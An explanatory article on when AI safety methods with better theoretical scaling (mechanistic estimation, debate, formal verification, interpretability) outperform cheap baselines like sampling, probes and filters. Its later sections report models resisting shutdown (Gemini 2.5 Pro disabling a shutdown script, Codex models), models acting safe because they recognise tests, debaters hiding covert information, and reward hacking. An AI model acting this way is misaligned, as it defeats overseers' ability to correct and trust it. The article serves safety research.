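# When Safety Methods with Better Theoretical Scaling Beat Cheap Baselines

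## What a crossover point is and how one is measured

AI safety research develops methods for finding, measuring and preventing harmful behaviour by AI systems. Many of the methods in daily use are simple, such as blocking dangerous requests with a second model, or running a model many times and counting the failures. Other methods, such as mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour and structured debates between AI systems, rest on a theoretical argument that they will hold up better as models grow, as failures become rarer, or as AI systems take on work that people cannot check.

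Such arguments concern the limit, but a method can be better in the limit and still do worse at every size that anyone uses. An *asymptotic advantage* is a proved or expected lead that holds once some quantity is large enough, without specifying how large. The *crossover point* is that threshold, meaning the model size, budget, event rarity or amount of training at which one method overtakes another on a stated measure. The other method is often a *cheap baseline*, a simple method that any developer could use first, and then the crossover point determines whether the extra effort is worthwhile.

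### Exponents and constants

Suppose a baseline uses 10s² units of computing on a system of size s, and a rival method uses 10,000s. At s = 100, the baseline uses 100,000 units and the rival uses a million. At s = 1,000, the crossover point, both use 10 million, and beyond that the rival uses less by a growing margin. If an engineer rewrites the baseline so that it uses only 5s², the exponents stay the same but the crossover point moves to s = 2,000. A developer whose systems have size 1,500 should then switch back to the baseline.

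If two methods use resources in the amounts as^p and bs^q, with p larger than q, their curves cross at s = (b/a)^(1/(p − q)). When the exponents differ by one, as above, doubling b/a doubles the crossover point. When they differ by 0.2, doubling b/a multiplies the crossover point by 32. So when two methods have similar growth rates, it is almost impossible to predict the crossover point from theory alone, because ordinary programming work on either method can move it by an order of magnitude.

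### A worked case: fast matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in neural networks, is a well-measured example of a problem where asymptotically faster methods become faster in practice only for large matrices, if at all. The schoolbook method multiplies two n × n matrices in 2n³ − n² arithmetic operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to split each matrix into four blocks and combine them with seven block multiplications instead of eight, using extra additions. Doing this once takes 1.75n³ + 2.75n² operations, which is fewer than the schoolbook method when n is greater than 15. Repeating the process on smaller and smaller blocks lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

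By operation count alone, the crossover point is n = 16. In *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures*, Pogue and Nicolici (2025) compare that figure with the speedups earlier researchers measured on ordinary processors and graphics chips, which began at sizes between 896 and 20,000. The operation count leaves out the time a machine spends reading and storing the intermediate matrices. When Pogue and Nicolici designed circuits specifically for Strassen's method, they saved hardware on matrices as small as 24 × 24, so the crossover point depends on the machine as well as the algorithm.

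The crossover point also depends on how well each method is programmed. *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with BLIS* (2016) describes a version that overtook the standard routine at about n = 500, on a type of processor where earlier versions had needed about 2,000. Work on the method with the worse exponent can matter just as much. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (Dayton and Baker, 2026) repeats Strassen's trick on only four of the seven block products at each level. The number of operations then grows as n³ again, with a constant that is ideally 75% of the schoolbook method's. The program took 80% of the time of the standard library. Over the sizes tested, it also pulled ahead of a conventional Strassen program as the matrices grew, despite its worse exponent, because it needed less memory.

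Meanwhile theorists have kept lowering the exponent. Coppersmith and Winograd had it below 2.3755 in 1990, and by August 2026 Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) had reached 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. Li (2026) points out in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* that all the progress between those two results was in the third decimal place. Then OpenAI proved a bound of 9/4, or 2.25, a huge step by the field's standards, but without constructing an algorithm that achieves it. Pass (2026) supplied one at the end of October in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* and called it "galactic", the usual word for an algorithm whose constants make it impractical for any real input. The programs people run still use the schoolbook method or Strassen's.

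### Which quantities can produce a crossing

A crossover between safety methods can be measured against the rarity of a failure as well as against size. Rarity matters most for *Monte Carlo sampling*, which estimates an average by running the model on random inputs and averaging the results, because rarer failures take more runs to observe. *Mechanistic estimation* approximates the same average from the network's weights, without running the network on inputs. The compute it needs depends more on the network's width (the number of units in a layer) and structure. *Competing with sampling*, a research agenda from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the hoped-for gain with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to estimate it. Someone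 who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million runs in all, and multiply the results.

A crossing can also occur as the adversary gets stronger. *Red-teaming* means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. A *filter* is a classifier that blocks unwanted inputs or outputs, and a *training-data filter* removes documents before training. Red-teaming and filters may be enough against a casual user but fail against someone with more time or computing than the defenders had. *Formal verification* replaces the search with a *certificate*, a machine-checkable proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, so extra effort gains an attacker nothing within that set. Developers can also seek proofs about the systems around a model, such as proofs that a program meets its specification, that private data never flows to an outside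 address, or that no single person's record changes a trained model's behaviour by more than a fixed amount. The baselines for these guarantees are software tests and filters.

Some researchers look for dangerous behaviour inside the network. A simple method is a *probe*, a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to detect a property from the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). Asking a model the question in a prompt takes even less compute. Circuit analysis is a more ambitious attempt to trace which internal parts produce a behaviour and how. It often relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features that people can try to interpret. Most of the compute for circuit analysis is spent before it answers the first question, so a comparison should vary either the compute budget or the number of questions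 that use the same upfront work.

When a person or a weaker model has to judge the work of a stronger one, the relevant quantity is the gap in ability between them. In *debate*, AI systems argue against each other before the weaker judge. Theorists have proved that, under idealised assumptions, this extends what a limited judge can decide. The baseline for debate is *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer before the judge. A judge can also supply the reward during training, as in *RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), where the judge is another AI model. The risk is *reward hacking*, in which a model gains reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. A model needs practice to find those errors, so the number of training steps also matters. A scoring method that is harder to exploit might look like a waste of money after a thousand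 steps but come out ahead after a hundred thousand.

### What a clean test record supports

Monte Carlo sampling is the only baseline here whose limit can be derived in a few lines of algebra. If a model fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in N runs is (1 − p)^N. At the usual 95% confidence, the largest p compatible with seeing no failures is the one that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/N. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 runs can therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 1 in 1,000. Ruling out rates above 1 in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure, and a system that handles a million requests a day could still fail about once a day.

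A test with no failures gives strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts are enough to test for a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence, so a benchmark of 520 is more than sufficient. But if the question is whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, a clean result on those 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. These calculations also assume that the scorer catches every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was before interpreting a zero. If the scorer misses half the failures, 3,000 runs with none detected support a bound of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000.

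The bound holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Running the model on today's documents, however many times, doesn't show what it does after that. Hilton is interested even in events rarer than one in a billion because a change in the inputs can make a negligible probability large.

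Agents that can retry a task raise a further difficulty. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages and an agent that has failed all ten tests at each stage. It calculates how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if the agent keeps its progress from the stages it has passed. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a stage in deployment than in the tests, which the tests cannot establish.

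None of this applies to a tester who searches for failures instead of sampling at random, so a method that beats random sampling may not beat red-teaming. Kaur calculates that if a red-teaming procedure would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single unsuccessful attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts without a failure on a fixed benchmark aimed at a 1-in-1,000 failure. Those success rates are invented for illustration, and a tester facing a new kind of failure rarely knows the real ones.

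The sampling limit also shows why a crossover point needs a stated measure. Suppose analyzing a network's weights takes as much compute as 10 million runs. If the aim is to show that a failure rate is below some limit, sampling with the same compute works down to 3 in 10 million, and the analysis can only help with rarer events. If the aim is to estimate a failure rate p to within about 10%, sampling needs roughly 100/p runs, so it works only down to 1 in 100,000. Changing the aim therefore moves the crossover point by a factor of more than thirty.

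### What makes a comparison fair

The method and the baseline should get equal compute, including any compute used for preparation. ARC's standard for its own work is that an estimator that takes about as long as N runs of the model should have an average squared error no larger than N random runs would give, which is the variance of the output divided by N. But the estimator also receives an explanation of the network's structure. In the version of the standard for trained networks, finding that explanation may take about as much compute as training did, which by the usual rule of thumb is enough to run the model over its whole training data about three times. Leaving this compute out of the comparison would be worse than counting all of it against one estimate, though that would be harsh if the explanation can be reused for thousands of estimates.

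The baseline needs as much tuning as its rival, for the reason the matrix programs illustrate. Hilton's team tuned its baselines carefully in 2024 experiments on small language models. The models are now outdated, but the test design is still a good one to follow. Each method could use computation equivalent to about 100,000 runs. The target events had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and the team did a billion runs once to learn the true values. The team also worked hard on methods that search for likely inputs without analysing the network's structure. These outperformed the team's own method, which had beaten plain random sampling. If random sampling had been the only baseline, the experiment would have looked like a success for analysing the network's structure.

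Both methods also have to do the same task, with the same inputs, the same definition of failure and the same judge. A certificate that covers small changes to an image and a filter that stops harmful requests in a chat have no crossover point, because no common measure applies to both. A crossing observed with tests on both sides of it is much better evidence than one extrapolated from a fitted curve, because a small error in the slope can move the estimated crossing a long way.

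Finally, an estimate, a test result and a guarantee are different kinds of claim, so their numbers can't be compared directly. ARC's figure of 10⁻¹⁸ is an estimate that assumes the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. The 3/N bound is a test result based on samples from a known distribution, and it has a known chance of being wrong. A certificate is a guarantee with no such chance of error, but it covers only the property and the set of inputs its makers specified, and an attacker can choose an input outside that set.

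## The case for methods that scale better

Researchers who work on better-scaling methods argue that cheap baselines work only while failures are common enough to observe and simple enough for people to recognise, and that this may not last. Their argument does not depend on their methods outperforming the baselines today.

### Failures too rare to observe

Training can correct a behaviour only if the behaviour turns up during training. If a model would cause a catastrophe on one input in a billion, ten million training examples have about a 1% chance of including such an input. Searching for bad inputs improves the odds, and ARC starts from a scheme that does this. One process looks for the kinds of input most likely to lead to catastrophe, while another adjusts the model to make catastrophe less likely on them. A separate AI system, the catastrophe detector, classifies the outputs. Both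 processes require an estimate of how often the detector would report a catastrophe. If reports are rare even on the inputs the search selects, random samples give the two processes almost no information.

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. *Returning to ARC* (2026) says that AI systems already know when people are evaluating them, and that a system whose goal was to get itself deployed would do whatever made it look aligned. Such a system would never fail a test, however many tests people ran.

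ARC's plan, as one of its researchers describes it, is to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the weights instead. Software would monitor the model throughout training, record structure as it forms, and turn that record into advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator would use the advice and a description of the expected inputs to estimate the probability, and training would then push this estimate down. The software has to monitor the model from the start because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a finished network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them would be hopeless.

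ARC's estimator must never extrapolate from inputs it has checked to inputs it has not. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a rough analysis of its weights predicts an average output of 0, and the network returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. ARC's estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, counting only those hundred inputs, until it was given an explanation of why the network returns 1. A hundred good answers on a safety test would likewise barely change the estimate, which is what a developer needs if the model might be behaving well only because it is in a test.

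The plan relies on a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, that some estimator of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling. The conjecture rests on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. The director considers this very likely, since mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they found. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, which the director puts at less than 50-50. Whether the method is practical depends on this second bet, because an explanation that took a thousand times as much compute as training would be useless.

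The approach has other gaps. ARC's researcher says the organisation does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. The estimator also has to withstand reward hacking, because training would optimise directly against its output. And even a perfect estimate of how often the detector reports a catastrophe will exclude any kind of catastrophe the detector misses.

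### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

Debate is meant to expose mistakes that a person would not recognise even after seeing them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to win debates in which they take turns making short statements and a human decides which said the most true and useful things. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

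One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, the first debater, Alice, claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge cannot count that far but can add and can check whether a single number is prime. Alice has to split the claim into two halves. She gives 15 primes from 1 to 50, which is correct, and 11 from 51 to 100, where there are 10. The second debater, Bob, points to the false half, and Alice has to split that. They repeat this as the false count narrows to 76–100, 89–100, 95–100, 98–100 and 98–99. After the seventh split, Alice is claiming that 99 is prime. The judge divides 99 by three and sees that it is not, so Bob wins.

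Because each split halves the range, a dispute about the number of primes up to 2²⁰⁰ takes 200 splits. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need around 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

Their theorem generalises this. A judge working alone in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, can settle problems in the class P. If one AI supplies a solution for the judge to check, the judge can settle problems in NP. Each further exchange adds another layer of move and reply. If the number of exchanges can also grow polynomially, the judge can, under optimal play, settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves is one such problem.

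"Optimal play" is a strong assumption. Bob always knew which half of Alice's claim was false, but for the primes up to 2²⁰⁰, knowing that could require the original calculation, which nobody can do. The theorem also assumes that the judge gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach PSPACE. They worry, among other things, that people may stick with a false belief whatever Bob says.

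*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption of all-powerful debaters and works out how much the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob names an operation whose result is wrong. The judge reads the name of that operation, its two inputs and its result. For a computation with s operations, this is log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion operations. It is hard to imagine a better growth rate if human attention is the scarce resource. The work moves to Alice, who has to write out the billion results, and to Bob, who has to find the mistake.

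### Debaters with limited computing

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for an all-powerful honest debater. In its protocol, the honest side needs little more time than solving the problem takes, and it still wins against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed no matter how long the computation is.

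A fixed number of human judgements can still be large. Because people disagree, one version of the protocol treats each human judgement as random and has the judge estimate what share of people would agree with a disputed step. The number of judgements grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final answer depends on shifts in human opinion. If K = 1, a shift of one percentage point in opinion moves the final probability by at most one point. The published protocol then requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because it has to estimate the share to within 1 in 600. Its computer-checked proof uses different constants, and better ones may be possible. Still, the advantage is asymptotic, and the theorem doesn't establish where the crossover point with an ordinary review would be.

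The protocol also requires Alice to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this written argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI itself can reach the answer in a few steps. Recursive debate, as in the prime-counting example, avoids this problem by expanding only the disputed part.

But recursion has a serious weakness, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* in 2020 after running debates between people on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Their example is a large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is, because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The opponent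 knows that one of these statements is false, but has to factor the number to find out which. In this case, splitting the claim into parts helps the dishonest debater hide the error, although it exposed Alice's false count.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this trick. The physics arguments were harder, because honest and dishonest ones looked alike. Both were long chains in which nearly every step was correct. If one step in a thousand is wrong and nobody knows which, a random check finds it one time in a thousand, and checking every step takes the work that debate was supposed to save. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could have verified with that power. In complexity terms, this reduces the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, roughly the problems whose solutions have short proofs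 that a randomised checker can verify quickly.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by having Bob estimate how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true, which is easier than finding the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, neither debater can tell which, and Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks, Bob's estimate is usually off by only 0.1, so she has little to win. If she does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to 0.01.

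The theorem shows that an honest Alice can win if she knows the answer to every subclaim and the argument is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Against a dishonest Alice, Bob can win on average over many questions, whether or not the argument is stable. A correct but unstable argument therefore loses, which is safer than a dishonest argument winning.

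Bob's compute is supposed to be comparable to Alice's, but the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. With ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so the theory is only useful when each claim splits into very few parts. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 research papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than 1 in 4 chance of catching an error. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

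Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of success at each level, so he catches a false claim through d levels with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and each claim rests on 99 others through three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom, but about 190 runs of the debate, each ending in one human judgement, are enough to catch a false claim with 95% probability. Unlike the 2025 result, this guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

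Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better than ρᵈ if it can access human judgement only by asking for it. For a claim that needs all of its q parts to be true, ρ equals q, so the saving disappears. Many safety claims have this form. For example, a program is free of backdoors only if every one of its functions is. Debate can still help with such claims, but only if Bob is good enough to find the backdoor, which the theory does not guarantee.

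A single untrusted system may be enough, without a second debater. Older interactive proofs let one such system convince a weak judge, but they require the exact code of the computation, and human judgement has no code to inspect. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) work around this for computations whose answer stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human judgements are wrong. The judge then needs to check only on the order of 1/ε of them. They also consider it unrealistic to assume, as debate does, that there are two equally capable systems, one of them honest. Their method and that of Li and colleagues both save effort by spot-checking arguments that contain some redundancy. A sensible reviewer with no theory would do something similar, so an experiment on debate should include random spot checks among its baselines.

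All these theorems assume that both sides already know how to play the debate. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study whether debaters can learn to play it from the judge's verdicts. They construct cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating ones would after a fixed number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts can also cause disproportionately many mistakes. In some of their cases, the number of mistakes is at least proportional to the number of wrong verdicts multiplied by the problem's difficulty, whereas in ordinary online learning the error rate settles to the rate of wrong labels. These are worst cases and may be rare in practice, but they show that proving the honest side can win does not guarantee that training will produce honest systems.

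*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can pass the judge information about an unrelated matter. It can do this by shading its probability reports slightly, without hurting its chance of winning. Each report reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

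In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose replacing judgements of safety with quantitative guarantees. They define a guaranteed safe system as one that has such a guarantee, built from three components. A *world model* describes how the system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with a proof or with a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

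For an AI system that controls the gates of a dam, the world model would describe the possible inflows and how the gates respond, and the specification might be that the water never rises above a certain height. The verifier would have to check every inflow the model allows, including combinations that no tester had thought of. It could apply the same check to a far more capable controller, without anyone having to understand the controller's reasoning or trust its intentions. That is the reason to expect such guarantees to outlast methods that depend on human judgement.

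The guarantee depends on both the world model and the specification. The probability of harm is at most the verifier's limit plus the probability that either one leaves out something important. If the verifier's limit is one in a billion but there is one chance in a thousand that the model is wrong, the overall limit is about one in a thousand, and a tighter proof would barely lower it. The framework addresses this by making the world model cautious, so that where possible it allows for more than could really happen. This is realistic for a dam, but for a general assistant, somebody would have to specify what counts as harm in a conversation and model how millions of people react to advice.

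### Would waiting be too late?

One argument for all three programmes is that cheap baselines may fail quite suddenly once models become more capable than their overseers, so a developer who waits for a measured crossover will have nothing ready. *Returning to ARC* makes a version of this argument and puts a 20–30% chance on existing alignment and control methods breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Many of these methods rely on people recognising malicious behaviour, so they could all stop working at about the same time. Developers might then have months or years to find alternatives during a crisis, with AI assistants whose conceptual work they could not trust.

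If a replacement takes five years to develop and the warning comes two years before the baseline fails, work has to begin at least three years before the warning. The same problem arises whenever development takes longer than the notice, even if the baseline fails gradually. This is a good argument for starting the research early, but it doesn't justify deploying an unfinished method in place of a baseline that still performs better.

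It is much less clear how much warning developers would get. The essay says that nobody knows when the breakdown would come, but that uncertainty is not evidence that it would be abrupt. Developers can also create the gap deliberately, by having weaker people or models oversee a stronger model on tasks whose answers the experimenters know. If a baseline's error rate climbs as the gap widens, they can anticipate the crossover point before real overseers reach it. The main threat to such experiments is that the model may recognise them. Its measured error rate could then stay flat until it had a real opportunity to misbehave without being caught. The "too late" argument is strongest for that kind of failure.

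The argument also rests on the assumption that the alternatives would still work when the baselines fail. In the director's account, that failure comes when people rely on advice they can't trust and fail to recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. A debate ends with a judge checking the step that a debater has pointed out, so debate could fail at the same point unless the debaters can still reduce the dispute to something people understand. ARC's plan needs a detector that recognises catastrophes, and a guaranteed safe system needs someone to write the specification, so both are still partly limited by human judgement.

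The director's own estimates support a hedge more than a change of course. *Returning to ARC* gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut a 20% risk of AI takeover to 19.6%. One commenter objected that existing methods already fail to align existing models. The director replied that methods "break down" only when developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. By that definition, the director thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could scale but that developers will apply them badly, and calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. If ARC's technical bet fails, the director sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months, early enough to redirect the effort to better baselines.

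## The case for cheap baselines, and for choosing task by task

Other researchers would now put most of that effort into baselines, and some used to work on the ambitious alternative. Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a neural network's weights and activations produce its behaviour. The team once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but in December 2025 it announced a change of course. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) asked the rest of the field to judge every method by whether it helps with a real task.

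### Beating the simple alternative

Nobody can test a method on AI systems that don't exist yet, so Nanda and colleagues use a *proxy task*, an objective test on current models whose result would change their minds about progress towards a safety goal. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, one group can train a model to have a secret aim and another can try to discover it. Researchers should start with the quickest method, which might be prompting, a probe, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or *steering* (adding a fixed vector to the model's activations to change its behavior). They should develop something new only when these fail.

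The team learned this from its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it tracked how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations and how few features they needed. It found designs that scored better, but couldn't tell how much a better score mattered in practice. Testing on practical tasks was more informative, and on several, simpler methods did at least as well as the autoencoders.

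In a later project, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model was solving maths problems in a terminal, and a message said that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added a statement that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not go on to analyse the network. Palisade, a research group that studies this behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown despite the same clarification. Reading the reasoning and testing a prompt change gave the right diagnosis for Gemini, but other models may need a separate diagnosis.

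In 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests dropped to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The vector might also contain concepts that cause misbehaviour by themselves, though Nanda and colleagues doubt that this explains the result. The case favours simple methods, but not those that look only at a model's outputs, which had failed here.

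### Why simple methods might keep up

Some baselines improve as models do. If a filter is a language model with written instructions, a developer can upgrade it by swapping in a newer model. But the models it monitors also improve, which can make a baseline worse, as the misleading 0% for Sonnet 4.5 shows.

Needing little computation is a more dependable advantage. A linear probe that reads 10,000 activations needs about 10,000 multiplications for each token (a piece of text about as long as a short word). A model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters needs around 100 billion multiplications to process that token, so the probe increases the computation by about one part in ten million. Complicated methods also have more settings to tune and more places for bugs, which slows work on large models. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025, Nanda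 described becoming "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work.

Nanda also wants developers to combine several imperfect methods. If three defences each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if 2% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three share, at least 2% get through, and a fourth defence with the same weakness won't stop those attacks. A method that fails in different ways can therefore be worth adding even if it is weaker on its own.

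Pragmatists apply the same reasoning to looking for deception inside a model. The usual argument for looking there is that a deceptive model can tell its testers what they want to hear, but faking its internal computation would be much harder. Nanda and colleagues no longer think that methods using internals are inherently more rigorous. Sparse autoencoders leave part of the activations unexplained, and when researchers disable one component of a network, others may compensate and hide its role. If an analysis accounts for 99% of a model's activity and finds no deception, the deception could still be in the remaining 1%, much as a rare failure can escape a long series of clean tests. Developers can also improve tests that don't look inside the model. They can put the same question to many copies of a model that cannot coordinate their answers, or edit its written reasoning so that it appears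 to have concluded that nobody is testing it.

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, likens the pragmatic approach to changing a broken program's settings until it works again. The fix may hold, but someone who doesn't know why it works can't tell when it will stop working. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, worries that research that teaches something about models without improving a metric may die out, because people who study internals do extra work and then compete with methods that skip it. Losing a comparison can also be misleading. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes the failure of sparse-autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data to training data that did not determine which features should carry over.

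Nanda and colleagues agree that some of the field should pursue basic science. They claim that one more researcher would usually do more good on practical tasks, but that is hard to check. The case for cheap baselines is much clearer for a developer deciding what to deploy this month, because a method that performs worse than a well-written prompt isn't useful yet, whatever the reason.

### What a proof leaves out

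Proofs are meant to remove guesswork about untested inputs. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that a proof covers only a formal description of the world, and that nobody can write a good enough description for most serious harms.

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not guarantee a successful landing, or even rule out a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributed about a fifth of the risk to software. Eliminating software failures would therefore have cut the failure rate from roughly 50% to 40%.

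Dickson's harder example is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. Proving this would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals of this kind would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The difficulty was in modelling the world and specifying what to prove. AI has since become far better at proving theorems, but Dickson already expected AI to help with that part.

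Even a perfect simulation would not settle what counts as harm. For example, a genuine photograph posted out of context can mislead people, so a definition of misinformation would have to cover some true statements.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a specification can be useful without defining harm in general. Ammann suggests guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect people by checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. That requires a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body. This conservative rule would also forbid some useful gene therapies, and it would miss other harms on Dickson's list, such as a sequence that someone inserts directly into human DNA with gene-editing tools.

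A specification can be even narrower. A commenter on Dickson's essay points out that the original proposals included a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The cheap baseline is a filter that checks each order against a list of those pathogens. A proof could guarantee that no listed sequence gets past the check, but it can't make the list more complete.

Ammann also describes a design in which the verifier checks only that a simple backup system could still prevent a failure. Suppose the AI system that controls a dam's gates must keep the water below 100 metres. Its next decision could raise the level by up to 2 metres, and after a backup opens every gate, the water might rise 1 metre more before it starts to fall. The AI can therefore stay in control while the level is below 97 metres, and the backup takes over once it reaches 97. The verifier has to predict the level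 only a short time ahead.

Dickson also takes the proposal to promise a failure rate of zero, which, as Martinez Suñe points out in a reply, it does not.

These replies work best where scientists understand the system well, and Ammann accepts that chatbots are a poor fit. Electricity grids, supply chains and software fit better. Ammann also wants the approach to handle AI systems that might manipulate people, but a commenter on the reply asks how anyone could specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Ammann proposes containing the AI by letting it output only a solution that is provably correct and provably unique. The AI could then choose only whether to give that solution, so it would have almost no way to hide a message in it. The commenter asks how much economically valuable work has that form. Probably not much does, since most reports, designs and programs have many acceptable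 versions. In such cases Ammann would allow a looser limit on the AI's choices, though this would be somewhat less rigorous.

### Choosing by the quality of supervision

Whether an elaborate method is worthwhile may depend on the task. If a behaviour is easy to elicit and easy to detect, ordinary training will probably fix it better than a technique that relies on understanding the model. Training needs inputs on which the model might misbehave and a way to tell whether it did. With both, a developer can keep training until the problem goes away.

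To make a chatbot flatter its users less, a developer could compute a steering vector from examples of flattering and candid answers, or train the model directly on the same examples. There is little reason to expect the vector to work better. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) cite AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods on which prompting and training often outperformed interpretability methods. They want such comparisons to become a standard test of success, but they also identify areas where understanding a model should have a particular advantage, including failures that persist as models grow.

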